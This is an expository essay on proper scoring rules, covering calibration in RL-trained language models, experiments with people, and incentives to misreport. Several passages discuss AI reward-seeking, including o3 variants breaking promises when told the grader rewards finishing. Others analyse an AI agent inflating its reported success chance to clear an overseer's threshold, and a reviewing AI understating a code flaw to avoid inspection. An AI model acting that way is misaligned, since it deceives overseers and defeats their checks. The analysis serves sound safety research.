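where πᵢ is the current probability of printing that number. A number that the model rarely prints therefore gets a weak push, however good it is. In the example with 0.7 and 0.9, the slope for 0.7 is 0.0004 when the model prints it 1% of the time, and 0.01 when it prints it half the time.

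Sampling makes this worse under GRPO. If the model prints 0.7 once in a hundred answers, 92% of groups of eight answers contain no 0.7 at all. When all eight forecasts are 0.9, they earn the same reward and the algorithm has nothing to compare. (The way GRPO rescales rewards within a group can introduce a further bias.)

Wang and colleagues then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. The ECE fell, but the confidences became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model had mostly shifted probability among a few familiar numbers until its stated confidence was about right on average.

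Turtel and colleagues trained copies of one model on five strictly proper rules, with everything else the same, and measured expected calibration errors from 0.043 to 0.095. Reporting the true probabilities is optimal under all five rules, so the copies can't all have reached that optimum. The differences could come from unfinished training or from a limit on what the model can represent. If it can't represent the true probabilities, different rules may favor different approximations.

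### Proper scores in a restricted class of models

Even when training finds the best model in a limited class, that model's forecasts can be badly calibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with logistic regression, which makes the log-odds of the event a straight-line function of its input x. In half the cases the event doesn't happen, and x is spread evenly between −3 and 1. In the other half it happens, and x is spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of the event is therefore 0 when x is below −1, one half when x is between −1 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1.

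Logistic regression can't produce two jumps, so its best fit under the logarithmic rule is a smooth curve with log-odds of about 1.45x. Where the curve gives a probability of 0.75, the event happens half the time, and where it gives 0.9, the event always happens. A logistic regression that always gives 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its average score is −0.69, compared with −0.42 for the curve. The rule correctly gives the curve a higher score because it is more informative, even though it is miscalibrated.

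Logistic regression lacks a way to adjust its own output. For any strictly proper rule, Błasiok and colleagues show that forecasts are perfectly calibrated if and only if no recoding of them, such as changing every 0.9 to 0.7, improves the expected score. If the forecasts are calibrated, events with a forecast of v happen with frequency v, so v is already the best number to give them. If the forecasts aren't calibrated, replacing each one with the frequency of the events that received it raises the expected score.

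A neural network can't carry out every possible recoding, so the main theorem considers only gradual ones. It compares two quantities for the Brier score, both of which use adjustments η(r) that never change faster than r does.

- The post-processing gap is the largest improvement in expected score from replacing every report r with r + η(r), which must stay between 0 and 1.
- The smooth calibration error is the largest average value of (y − r)·η(r), with η(r) between −1 and 1. It is zero only if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

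The theorem is that

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ gap ≤ 2 × (smooth calibration error)

The proof takes two steps.

1. Replacing r with r + η(r) improves the score by 2(y − r)η(r) − η(r)². The second term can only reduce the improvement, so the average improvement is at most twice the smooth calibration error.
2. Let β be the smooth calibration error, and take the η that attains it. Moving each report by β·η(r), without going past 0 or 1, improves the average score by at least 2β² − β² = β². The gap is therefore at least β².

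The square in the first inequality again comes from the expected score being flat near its maximum. If no gradual adjustment can improve a model's score by more than 0.0025, its smooth calibration error can still be as large as 0.05. A model whose reports are all 0.05 too high reaches that limit exactly.

The condition can hold for a model that is far from the best possible forecaster. Suppose training minimizes the squared error plus λ times a measure of the model's complexity, over a class that includes every gradually adjusted model. Suppose also that an adjustment adds at most 1 to the complexity. An adjustment that improved the squared error by more than λ would then lower the total that training has already minimized, so the trained model's gap is at most λ and its smooth calibration error is at most √λ. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that large neural networks are often calibrated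 for a similar reason: a few extra layers can carry out any simple adjustment, so good training leaves little to gain from one. They call the version of this idea for ordinary gradient training informal and speculative. The idea also requires that the adjustment not help on new data, which may explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers, trained to fit small datasets perfectly, was poorly calibrated.

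For the logarithmic rule, the corresponding theorem applies the adjustments to the log-odds. In a follow-up, also from 2023, Błasiok and Nakkiran completed the theorem by proving that such adjustments can improve nearly calibrated forecasts only slightly.

Reinforcement learning on printed numbers fits this argument less well. A language model can surely represent a change as simple as printing 0.7 instead of 0.9, but if it almost never prints 0.7, training hardly pushes it toward that change. The theorem also covers only the gains from replacing each printed number with another. If a model prints 0.7 on every question and is right 70% of the time, no replacement improves its score, even if its internal computations separate the easy questions from the hard ones.

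### Whether the trained model wants the reward

The formulas so far describe which outputs training favors. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that this doesn't imply the trained model will itself pursue reward, though many people expect it to. A model that did would be something like the theorem's expected-score maximizer. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward.

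In training, a reward makes the computations that led to it more likely to recur. Suppose an engineer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The computations active at that moment concern trash and cans, so training strengthens those. It strengthens computations about the button only if the robot is already running them and acting on them. Similarly, if a forecasting model looks up how often similar events happen, adjusts for the news and prints the result, training will strengthen those steps, and none of them has to represent a score.

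Turner argues that training for high reward need not produce agents that seek it, because selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the robot gets a reward exactly when it reaches the only red object in the room, training favors reaching red objects as much as it favors seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected humans for genetic fitness without producing people who care mainly about it. Some theorems guarantee convergence to the reward-maximizing policy, but they require the agent to explore in ways that no real agent would survive. A note added in 2023 limits the essay's argument to policy-gradient methods that work without a model of the environment.

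Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to get more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should come to favor the first policy. Christiano also found the comparison with humans weak, because much besides reward learning shapes what people want. Lukas Finnveden added that the two policies compete whenever the reward departs even slightly from the task. For instance, if human raters supply the reward, a model can almost always get slightly more of it by working out what the raters will like. Steven Byrnes countered that an agent may come to want the completed task early on, while completing it is still what gets rewarded, and may then avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Byrnes still would have softened the claim from "won't"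 maximize reward to "won't necessarily".

Finnveden's point is weaker when the reward is a strictly proper score and the model can't influence the outcome. Forecasting accurately and maximizing the score then lead to the same report, so training gives a reward-seeker no advantage over an accurate forecaster. For the same reason, engineers can't tell from the training scores which of the two they have. A truncated score can restore the advantage. With the floored logarithmic score, a model that pursued the score would report 0 for events it thought had a 1 in 500 chance.

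Newer evidence shows that training can make models more sensitive to what they believe earns reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 that had undergone reinforcement learning for capabilities but no safety training, and trained two copies of each on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. With a late version of o3, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other copy 9%. With an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

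This weakens the view that reward-seeking is unlikely, at least for language models, which have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Turner had said the essay did not analyze that case. But Højmark and colleagues measure whether beliefs about the grader change behavior, and a model could respond to such beliefs without valuing reward for its own sake, for example by pleasing the grader to protect some other goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motivations are about as plausible as a desire for reward. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* concludes about o3's reasoning late in training that "we can't tell what it is".

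The same method would work for forecasts. One copy of a model could learn from documents that its grader uses the Brier score, while another copy learns that its grader uses the linear score. If the second copy began to report probabilities near 0 and 1, that would show that its reports depend on what it had learned about the grader.

### Fitting the frequencies without a credence

A model that doesn't seek reward might still use a credence, but it can fit the frequencies without one, as the regression on barometer readings does. The simplest reporter that reinforcement learning can train is a table with eleven weights, one for each report from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The table starts with equal weights and answers questions on which the event happens 70% of the time. Under the Brier score, the update rule described above raises the weight of every report whose average reward exceeds the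 table's overall average. As that average rises, fewer reports exceed it, and after enough training the table outputs 0.7 almost every time.

No entry in the table represents rain. If the engineers replaced the weather with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the average updates and the resulting weights would be the same. With a separate table for each type of question and a way to recognize the type, the reports would be close to calibrated on every type.

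A language model computes far more than the table does, and it may use an estimate of the chance of rain when it prints a number. The difference could show up on questions unlike those in training. Suppose training included no radar images, and the radar image for the forecast day shows a clear sky. A reporter that uses a credence can lower its report as soon as it processes the image, while the table keeps printing 0.7 until enough new rewards have changed its weights.

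## Derivation: reporters that want something besides the score or can influence the event

A risk-neutral forecaster who finds the exact maximum will still misreport if her report earns her anything besides the score. Suppose a television station pays her the Brier score plus k times her report, because more viewers tune in when she predicts rain. Her expected payoff is

−p(1 − p) − (r − p)² + kr

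The slope, −2(r − p) + k, is zero at r = p + k/2. With k = 0.1 and a credence of 0.7, she reports 0.75. The shift lowers her expected score by 0.0025 and brings her an extra 0.005. Some shift is worthwhile however small k is, because the benefit grows in proportion to the shift while the loss grows with its square.

Under other rules, raising the report r changes her expected score at the rate (p − r)G″(r) and increases what she gets from the station at the rate k, so she reports the r at which (r − p)G″(r) = k. With the same k and credence, she reports 0.72 under the logarithmic rule.

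No strictly proper rule stays proper after such an addition. A payment that depends only on the report doesn't change the forecaster's stake in the outcome, S(r, 1) − S(r, 0), which is the slope of G. If the combined rule were proper, its curve would therefore have the same slope as G everywhere. The two curves could then differ only by a constant, so the extra payment would have to be the same for every report.

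A client who knows k can recover the reporter's credence by subtracting k/2 from the report, unless the report is 1, which the reporter gives for every credence above 1 − k/2. If the client doesn't know k, a report of 0.75 could mean a credence of 0.75 (k = 0), 0.7 (k = 0.1) or 0.5 (k = 0.5).

### A stake in the event, and a chance to hedge

Owning something that gains value when it rains affects the forecaster's report in the same way as the earlier one-dollar bonus for rain. Armantier and Treich (2010) prove in *Eliciting Beliefs* that such a bonus lowers a risk-averse reporter's report under every proper rule. Under the payment 1 − (r − y)², a $0.50 bonus for rain makes her total payment at r = 0.25 the same whether or not it rains, so she shades every report toward 0.25 instead of 0.5. With a $1 bonus, she underreports every credence between 0 and 1.

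Betting distorts the report in a different way. Let her stake any part of $0.50 on rain at odds of m to 1, and let W₁ and W₀ be her total wealth if it rains and if it stays dry. If she bets some of the money but not all of it, two conditions hold at her optimum:

- for the report: p(1 − r)u′(W₁) = (1 − p)r·u′(W₀)
- for the bet: p·m·u′(W₁) = (1 − p)u′(W₀)

Dividing the first by the second gives (1 − r)/m = r, so r = 1/(1 + m), which doesn't depend on her credence. She acts on her belief through the bet and uses the report only to move money between wet and dry days. With square-root utility and even odds, she reports 0.5 for every credence from 0.50 to 0.60. At 3 to 1, she reports 0.25 for every credence from 0.21 to 0.35, and at the lower end of that range she accepts a bet that loses money on average. Once she has bet everything at even odds, the bet works like the one-dollar bonus. Armantier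 and Treich's experiment broadly supports the predicted directions.

### Reports that someone acts on

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if rain is likely enough, and a forecaster related to the hall's owner. Suppose the mayor's threshold is 0.5 and the move is worth 0.04 to the forecaster on the Brier scale. If her credence is 0.35, reporting 0.5 loses her 0.0225 in expected score but gains her 0.04 from the move. She raises her report to the threshold whenever (0.5 − p)² is less than 0.04, which covers credences between 0.3 and 0.5. Even a benefit worth 1% of the score's range is enough to make her misreport credences up to 0.1 below the threshold.

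The client can deduct the 0.04 from her pay whenever the mayor chooses the hall. Boutilier proves that every proper rule for such an expert is an ordinary proper score minus her own gain from the decision, so the client has to know that gain. If he knows her benefit from each decision only to within a range of 0.01, she may gain up to 0.02 by misreporting, enough to make a misreport of up to 0.14 worthwhile under the Brier score. He can reduce the distortion by concentrating the rule's weight near the threshold. The remaining misreports do limited harm because the mayor is nearly indifferent between the two venues near the threshold.

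An AI agent that needs approval is in much the same position as the forecaster. In the model of Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, the agent reports the probability that its action will succeed, and an overseer approves the action if the report reaches a threshold t. The agent's payoff is w_C times its Brier score, plus w_A times a task reward R if the overseer approves. It inflates a lower credence to t whenever

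w_A·R > w_C(t − p)²

If the probability of approval rises gradually with the report, the agent shifts its report as it would for a fixed benefit per point, with k equal to w_A·R/w_C times the slope of that probability.

The "trilemma" is that an agent can't always choose the most useful action, report its true chance of success and act without being stopped, if some of the most useful actions fall below the threshold. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and the overseer's best response is more informative. Suppose the overseer wants to approve actions with at least a 0.7 chance of success, and w_A·R/w_C is 0.04. The agent is willing to inflate its report by up to 0.2, so the overseer should set the threshold at 0.9. Agents with credences from 0.7 to 0.9 then report 0.9, and those below 0.7 don't find it worthwhile to inflate that far. The overseer therefore approves exactly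 the right actions despite receiving false reports. If the ratio exceeds 0.09, even a threshold of 1 doesn't keep out all agents below 0.7.

A calibration check can miss the problem, because an agent that succeeds 80% of the time can report 0.8 for every action, which is calibrated on average and clears an approval threshold of 0.7. Lovén and colleagues suggest leaving the report to a separate critic whose reward doesn't depend on approval, or binding the agent to a reporting policy and passing doubtful tasks to someone else. The critic needs as much information as the agent about the chance of success, and someone has to enforce the reporting policy.

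This can happen even if the agent doesn't want autonomy, because the second term can be part of the training reward. If a model's reports scatter symmetrically around its true success rate, the higher ones win approval more often, and training pushes the average up. To illustrate the effect of selection, Lovén and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each task from a small open-weight model and kept the one with the highest combined payoff. On hard tasks with a threshold of 0.7, 66% of the chosen answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% without selection. Because the researchers chose the answers themselves and computed confidence from the model's token probabilities, the experiment shows what this payoff selects for, but not that the model itself inflates its confidence.

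### When the score creates the interest

A scoring rule can give an expert a preference about the client's decision even if she had none before. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) retells an example by Othman and Sandholm in which plan A succeeds with probability 0.5 and plan B with probability 0.25. The client will carry out whichever plan looks better and pay the expert the logarithmic score for her forecast about that plan. If she is honest, the client chooses A and her expected score is −0.69. If she reports 0.2 for A, the client chooses B and her expected score rises to −0.56, because B's outcome is easier to predict. The client never tries A, so no outcome can show that her forecast for A was dishonest. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, gives an extreme case in which the Brier score leads the expert to recommend a plan that is certain to end badly.

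*Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) characterizes the rules that avoid this. In one solution, the client chooses at random, giving every plan some chance, and divides the score by the probability he gave the plan he carries out. If he tries the worse-looking plan 1% of the time, he multiplies its score by 100. The probabilities then cancel in her expected payoff, so she can't gain by changing them. But the client must sometimes carry out the worse-looking plan, and Hudson objects that people often can't commit to that.

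If the client always takes the plan with the higher reported chance of success, he can pay the expert the Brier score plus 1 if the plan succeeds. An honest expert then expects p² from a plan that succeeds with probability p. That is 0.25 for A and 0.06 for B, so she wants him to choose A. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that proper rules for recommendations amount to selling the expert shares in the client's project at a range of prices. Such rules can strictly reward honesty only about the expected value of the recommended plan, and they require the client to be able to say what each outcome is worth to him.

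Hudson's alternative uses two or more predictors and pays each one her score minus the average score of the others. An easily predicted plan raises everyone's score equally, so nobody gains by steering the client toward it. If one predictor reports 0.2 for A and her rival honestly reports 0.5, a client who acts on the more favorable forecast chooses A, and the rival outscores her by 0.22 on average. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the client takes the best plan and gets honest forecasts about it. The proof assumes all the predictors know the true probabilities.

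### Predictions that change what they predict

Sometimes a forecast affects the event directly, as when a newspaper predicts a bank run and its readers withdraw their money. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses f(r) for the forecaster's credence after she publishes the report r. A report is self-consistent, or a fixed point, if f(r) = r.

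Suppose f(r) = 0.7 + 0.25(r − 0.7), so that raising the report by 0.1 makes a run 0.025 more likely. The only fixed point is 0.7. Her best report is different:

1. Publishing r gives her an expected score of G(r) + G′(r)(f(r) − r).
2. The slope of this expression is G′(r)f′(r) + G″(r)(f(r) − r).
3. Setting it to zero gives r − f(r) = f′(r)G′(r)/G″(r).
4. For the Brier score the right-hand side is 0.25(r − 0.5), and the solution is r = 0.8.

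She publishes 0.8, and the chance of a run becomes 0.725. Her expected score is −0.205, compared with −0.210 for the self-consistent report of 0.7. At 0.7 she scores 0.4 more if the run happens than if it doesn't, so she gains by making a run more likely, even if her report is somewhat less accurate. The product f′(r)G′(r) takes the place of k, the benefit per point of report.

A fixed point between 0 and 1 can therefore be optimal only if her report has no influence there or she has no stake there. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this coincidence has probability zero when f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions. In their simulations with five outcomes, the distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10.

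When there are several fixed points, the forecaster can also choose which one to bring about. In their bank example, the probability of a run after a report of r is f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9), which has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The Brier score favors 0.1 and 0.9 over 0.6, because an honest forecaster scores better when the outcome is more predictable. But her expected score is best if she reports 1, even though the probability of a run is then 0.946.

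With two outcomes, the designer can limit the error by making G′/G″ small everywhere. Setting G(r) = e^(Kr)/K makes this ratio 1/K. To keep the error below 0.01 when f has a slope of at most 0.25, K must be 25. The same small error then lowers the expected score about 485 million times as much at a credence of 0.9 as at 0.1. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any rule with such a guarantee, this unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. For three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, proposes adding audits with penalties, which assumes that an auditor can recognize manipulation.

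Another approach changes what the forecaster optimizes. She treats the current chance of a run as given, reports it, sees the new chance and reports again. Starting from 0.9 in the linear example, she reports 0.75, 0.71 and 0.70. This procedure gives her no incentive to steer the event, but her reports can still affect it. In the bank example, a first report of 0.5 eventually leads to 0.1, and a first report of 0.7 leads to 0.9.

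Training on past events resembles this second approach, because the outcomes are already fixed and a model can't raise its score by influencing them. Hudson lists ways a model might become manipulative anyway. It might search over possible reports for the highest expected score, or it might generalize from historical data to a setting where its forecasts have effects and it has information that they do. Selection among competing models could also favor those whose forecasts come true because people believed them.

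### When hiding a credence pays more than the score

Suppose an AI system reviews software containing a flaw it wants to keep, and engineers inspect the code whenever the system reports a probability above 0.01 that the code is flawed. Let p be the probability the system actually assigns to a flaw, B the value it places on avoiding inspection, and w the value it places on one unit of score. If the engineers eventually learn whether the code is flawed even without inspecting it, the system does at least as well by reporting honestly only if w·D(p, 0.01) is at least B, where D(p, 0.01) is the expected score it loses by reporting 0.01 instead of p. The table gives the smallest w that meets this condition.

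| Credence that the code is flawed | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.3B | 0.26B |
| 0.10 | 123B | 6.9B |
| 0.02 | 10,000B | 256B |

Under the Brier score, a nearly certain system has to value a unit of score more than it values keeping the flaw. The engineers can multiply the training reward by a thousand, but they don't directly set w, the weight the trained system gives the score against its other aims. Paying a human expert has a similar problem of scale. Boutilier shows that if the expert is free to stay silent, the client may have to offer her as much as the largest difference his decision could make to her.

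The problem is worse if the inspection is the only way to find the flaw. A report of 0.01 then prevents the inspection, the engineers record the code as sound, and the system scores −0.0001. An honest report of 0.9 has an expected score of −0.09. Because the dishonest report now scores higher, no value of w is large enough.

The engineers can't tell from the report whether the stakes were sufficient. They would need to know B, w and the system's credence, and a system whose credence really is 0.01 reports the same number. A long record helps reveal a constant bias, and according to Lovén and colleagues, detecting a shift of size Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² observations. A long record helps much less against a system that is honest almost all the time. One report of 0.01 in place of 0.90 among 10,000 honest ones lowers the average expected Brier score by 0.00008, even if the engineers learn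 every outcome.

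## Laboratory experiments with people paid by scoring rules

To test whether a forecaster's reports differ from her beliefs, an experimenter has to know what she believes. Experimental economists therefore ask about dice, urns and random numbers, because they can tell her the probabilities or let her work them out. If she knows that a number has an 80% chance of falling in some range but reports 74%, the 6-point difference comes from how she turns a probability into a report.

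To build the conversion tables in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians*, Offerman and colleagues paid 93 subjects by the Brier score, which economists call the quadratic scoring rule, for reports on events with twenty known probabilities. Only one of these probabilities was 0.5, so honest subjects would have reported 0.5 in 5% of cases, but the actual subjects did so in 15.3%. The tables recovered beliefs well from reports other than 0.5.

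### A modified payment for people who dislike losses

Offerman and Palley tried to remove the excess of 50% reports by changing the payment. They recruited 183 students at the University of Amsterdam for 20 rounds each. In each round, a student reported the chance that a random whole number from 0 to 100 would be no higher than a given limit, such as 45. A printed table listed what each report would pay. Under the ordinary Brier payment, a student could earn between €3 and €15, and a report of 50% guaranteed €12.

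In the loss-aversion model, anything below €12 feels like a loss. For one group, the experimenters divided these losses by 3.7, a figure they derived from published estimates of how people in general respond to losses, gains and probabilities. For another group, they divided them by 1.5. In the last group, each student first chose among twelve coin flips with different prizes, and that choice determined her divisor.

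| Payment | Students | Reports of exactly 50% | The same, when the true chance was about 45% or 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Brier | 45 | 39.8% | 62.2% |
| Losses divided by 1.5 | 42 | 23.5% | 39.3% |
| Losses divided by a personal factor | 50 | 16.0% | 24.0% |
| Losses divided by 3.7 | 46 | 10.1% | 22.8% |

Honest students would again have reported 50% about 5% of the time. With the divisor of 3.7, average reports matched the true probabilities almost exactly, and the typical error was about half as large as under the ordinary payment.

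Instead of being loss averse, some students may have made the safe reports because honesty gained them too little to be worth the trouble. At a true chance of 55%, an honest report under the ordinary payment earns €12.57 or €11.37, which averages only 3 cents more than the guaranteed €12. But if these students had otherwise been risk-neutral, they should have reported well past the truth under the modified payment, because a risk-neutral student with a credence of 0.55 does best under it by reporting 0.82. The average reports show no such overshoot, which favors loss aversion or something with the same effect.

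The personal divisors did no better than a divisor of 3.7 for everyone, and on average did slightly worse. Either a single choice among coin flips is a poor measure of a person's loss aversion, or the differences between people matter less than the model implies. The size of the problem also depends on the setup. Students in Amsterdam reported 50% in 39.8% of rounds under the ordinary payment, far more often than the 93 subjects in the 2009 experiment, although both groups faced a version of the same rule.

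### What higher pay, stakes and bets did

Experimenters commonly pay small amounts as a precaution, on the assumption that people are not risk-averse over small sums. Armantier and Treich tested the effect of larger payments in Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso, where their budget was enough to provide strong incentives. Their 301 subjects, all current or former university students, judged 30 events involving two ten-sided dice. The control group could earn up to 4,000 CFA francs, or about $9, under the Brier score. Another group could earn ten times as much, slightly more than a new graduate's average monthly salary.

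Subjects in the control group reported too high a probability for unlikely events and too low a probability for likely ones, with the crossover near one half. Subjects who could earn ten times as much moved their reports even further toward one half. Noise alone can't explain this, because its effect should weaken as payments rise. The pattern is consistent with people becoming less willing to risk a given share of their payment as the payment grows.

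A third group saw the high payments in their table but knew they would receive a flat 3,000 francs whatever they reported. Their reports were less biased than the control group's but noisier, and they more often gave the less likely of two events the higher probability. Armantier and Treich conclude that hypothetical payments may be better for researchers who care more about bias than noise. An earlier experiment by Sonnemans and Offerman found no difference between a flat fee and a scored payment, so the advantage may not be general.

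Other groups received a bonus if the event happened. A bonus of 2,000 francs lowered their reports for most events with a probability above 25%, and a bonus of 8,000 francs lowered them further. Both shifts were in the direction that expected utility theory predicts, but smaller than it predicts.

The remaining groups could bet up to 2,000 francs on the event, and got back twice or four times their bet if it happened. According to the theory, a subject who bets part of the money should give the same report over a range of probabilities. Subjects' reports became flatter but still rose with the probability. Subjects bet most on the most likely events and lowered their reports for those events, so the score partly insured them against losing the bet. They also bet some money on very unlikely events and held some back on nearly certain ones, neither of which the theory predicts.

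### Paying in chances of a prize

If the curvature of utility causes the distortion, paying people in chances of winning a fixed prize should remove it. Hossain and Okui (2013) tested this with their binarized rule, using events with known probabilities. Each subject reported under both the binarized rule and the ordinary Brier payment, and the reports were closer to the true probabilities under the binarized rule. *Replication* (Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh, 2020) nearly repeated the experiment but gave each subject only one of the two rules, as most researchers do. The binarized rule again produced more accurate reports, and risk-averse subjects distorted theirs under the Brier payment, as the theory predicts.

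Harrison and colleagues studied choices between gambles and found that paying people in chances of winning a prize made them behave as if they were risk-neutral, provided that the experiment involved no strategic interaction and avoided some common ways of paying for several choices at once. They then found evidence that the method also works when people report subjective probabilities.

Results like these soon led many economists to prefer the binarized rule. But they mostly show that it does better than the Brier payment, not how often people report honestly under it.

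### When knowing the incentives makes reports worse

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people report their beliefs more honestly when they understand what the binarized scoring rule pays. If the incentives work as intended, understanding them should make reports more honest, or at least not less honest.

They ran the experiment with about 60 University of Pittsburgh students in each group. In each of ten rounds, a computer chose a red or a blue urn. The experimenters told the students the chance that it would choose red, such as 8 in 10, and the students had to report how likely it was that the urn was red. The binarized rule then set each student's chance of winning $8. Every group heard that the most accurate guess would give them the best chance of the prize. The groups differed in what else they learned:

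- Students with full information read how the draw for the prize worked. As they moved a slider to choose their report, the screen showed their chance of winning with each urn. After each round they also saw the chance they had earned.
- A second group had all this and a calculator that combined the two chances into one.
- A third group read how the draw worked but saw no chances of winning.
- A fourth group learned nothing beyond the advice to be accurate and the size of the prize.

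Danz and colleagues call a report false if it differs from the stated probability.

| What students knew | False reports, all rounds | When red had a 50% chance | When it had another chance | False reports between the stated chance and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| Full information and a calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| How the draw worked | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
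| Only the advice to be accurate | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

The last two columns cover only rounds in which red did not have a 50% chance. Full information nearly doubled the overall rate of false reports. It made almost no difference when the urns were equally likely, and most of the extra false reports in other rounds erred toward 50%. The average false report under full information was off by 17 points.

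The numbers on the screen may explain this. With an 80% chance of red, an honest report gives a student a 96% chance of the prize if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. Moving the slider to 70% changes these to 91% and 51%. This lowers her overall chance from 84% to 83% and her expected earnings by 8 cents, because weighting the changes by the chances of red and blue gives a loss of 4 points and a gain of 3. Without the weighting, the move looks like a good trade, a loss of 5 points for a gain of 15. Moving the slider to 50% gives her a 75% chance with either urn. One participant who did this thought it was "my best chance of making the most money".

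The calculator reduced false reports, so some students had evidently failed to weight the two chances. Even with it, 39.8% of reports were false when red did not have a 50% chance, so many students may have liked having similar chances with both urns. Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain the false reports, because the rule is designed to make risk attitudes irrelevant and the students' choices in a separate test of risk attitudes did not predict who misreported.

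Another 60 students started with only the advice and then saw, at the end of each round, the chance of winning that their reports had earned. In the first two rounds, 21.7% of their reports were false, as in the group that never saw any numbers. The rate rose to 34.2% by the last two rounds, contrary to Brier's expectation that a little experience with the score would teach forecasters to be honest.

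To check whether the payments themselves were the problem, Danz and colleagues offered 162 people a choice of eleven pairs of lottery tickets, with the same chances of winning as under the binarized rule but no mention of beliefs. When the red ticket had a 20% chance of counting, 51% chose a pair whose chances of winning were closer together than those of the best pair, and 20% chose a pair whose chances were further apart. Their later review of this kind of test, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, distinguishes tests of how people behave within a mechanism from direct tests of whether they choose what its designers expect.

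The most accurate group in the main experiment did not know the details of the scoring rule, so those details cannot have made its members honest. The experimenters had told them that accuracy paid, and only one of the 60 asked for the details afterwards. Telling participants less would therefore improve the data, but researchers could then no longer claim that the incentives themselves produce honesty. In 70% of about 30 papers that used the binarized rule, researchers gave participants numerical information about the incentives.

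The ordinary Brier payment failed the same test. In an online experiment with 60 people in each group, those who saw the numbers gave false reports 39.2% of the time when the chance of red was not 50%, compared with 25.6% for those who did not. Again, measured risk attitudes did not predict who misreported, unlike in Erkal and colleagues' study. Curved utility could explain the pull toward one half under the Brier payment but not under the binarized rule, so at least some of what economists had attributed to risk aversion may come from a preference for evening out the payments.

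### Later checks and rival methods

*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, by Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, reanalyzed the Pittsburgh data and confirmed the bias toward the center. This supports the original analysis, but it used the same data, so it doesn't show that other people would behave the same way.

In *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared two paid methods, the binarized rule and the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, with simply asking people for their beliefs without paying for accuracy. In the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, a person in effect names the known chance of a prize that she would accept in exchange for a bet on the event. The experiment was run online, and the experimenters again supplied the probabilities. According to a summary of the study, the methods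 with better theoretical guarantees do not always produce better data.

Methods that compare a bet on an event with a bet at known odds have a further weakness when people report beliefs about themselves. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* finds that such a method made people's reported beliefs about their own performance 18% too high, because they liked betting on something under their control. When both bets depended on their own performance, this preference no longer favored either one.

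Danz and colleagues suggest asking people for less precise information about their beliefs, in exchange for an incentive that people can easily see. For example, if a researcher's theory predicts only that people will act when their credence exceeds 30%, the researcher can ask whether it does and attach a clear reward to the answer. Danz and colleagues also doubt that people have exact probabilities in mind for most questions, in which case no payment could elicit them.

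### Beliefs that nobody supplied

Most experimenters want to measure beliefs that they did not supply. Danz and colleagues therefore repeated a well-known 2007 study by Niederle and Vesterlund, in which men chose to compete in an arithmetic tournament more often than women who performed equally well, partly because the men were more confident of winning. Danz and colleagues asked students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, for the probability that they had come first in a group of four, and paid them by the binarized rule. Roughly half of the students saw the numbers behind the payment.

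Among students who did not see the numbers, men rated their own chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women did, after adjusting for performance. Among those who saw them, the difference was 4 points, which could easily be chance. In the first group, the gap between men's and women's rates of entering the tournament fell from 26 points to 15 after adjusting for confidence. In the second group, it rose from 36 points to 38. A researcher who had only the second group's data would conclude that confidence does not contribute to the gap.

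Because the experimenters assigned these students to the two groups at random, the difference in reports shows that the information changed what they reported. It does not show which group reported closer to its real credences, because nobody knew what those were. To judge that, Danz and colleagues rely on the urn experiment, where information had pulled reports away from known probabilities, and on the original study, which found the gap in confidence with a much simpler question about rank.

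When the true probabilities are unknown, researchers have to check reports indirectly. *Belief Elicitation: A Horse Race among Truth Serums* compares five paid methods with unpaid questions about a two-player game. It judges them by whether the reported probabilities add up properly, and by how well they predict the reporter's own moves and the other player's. Reports that are systematically shaded toward 0.5 can still pass the first check. If a risk-averse forecaster reports 0.74 for an event when her credence is 0.80, she will report 0.26 for the event not happening, where her credence is 0.20, and the two reports add up to 1.

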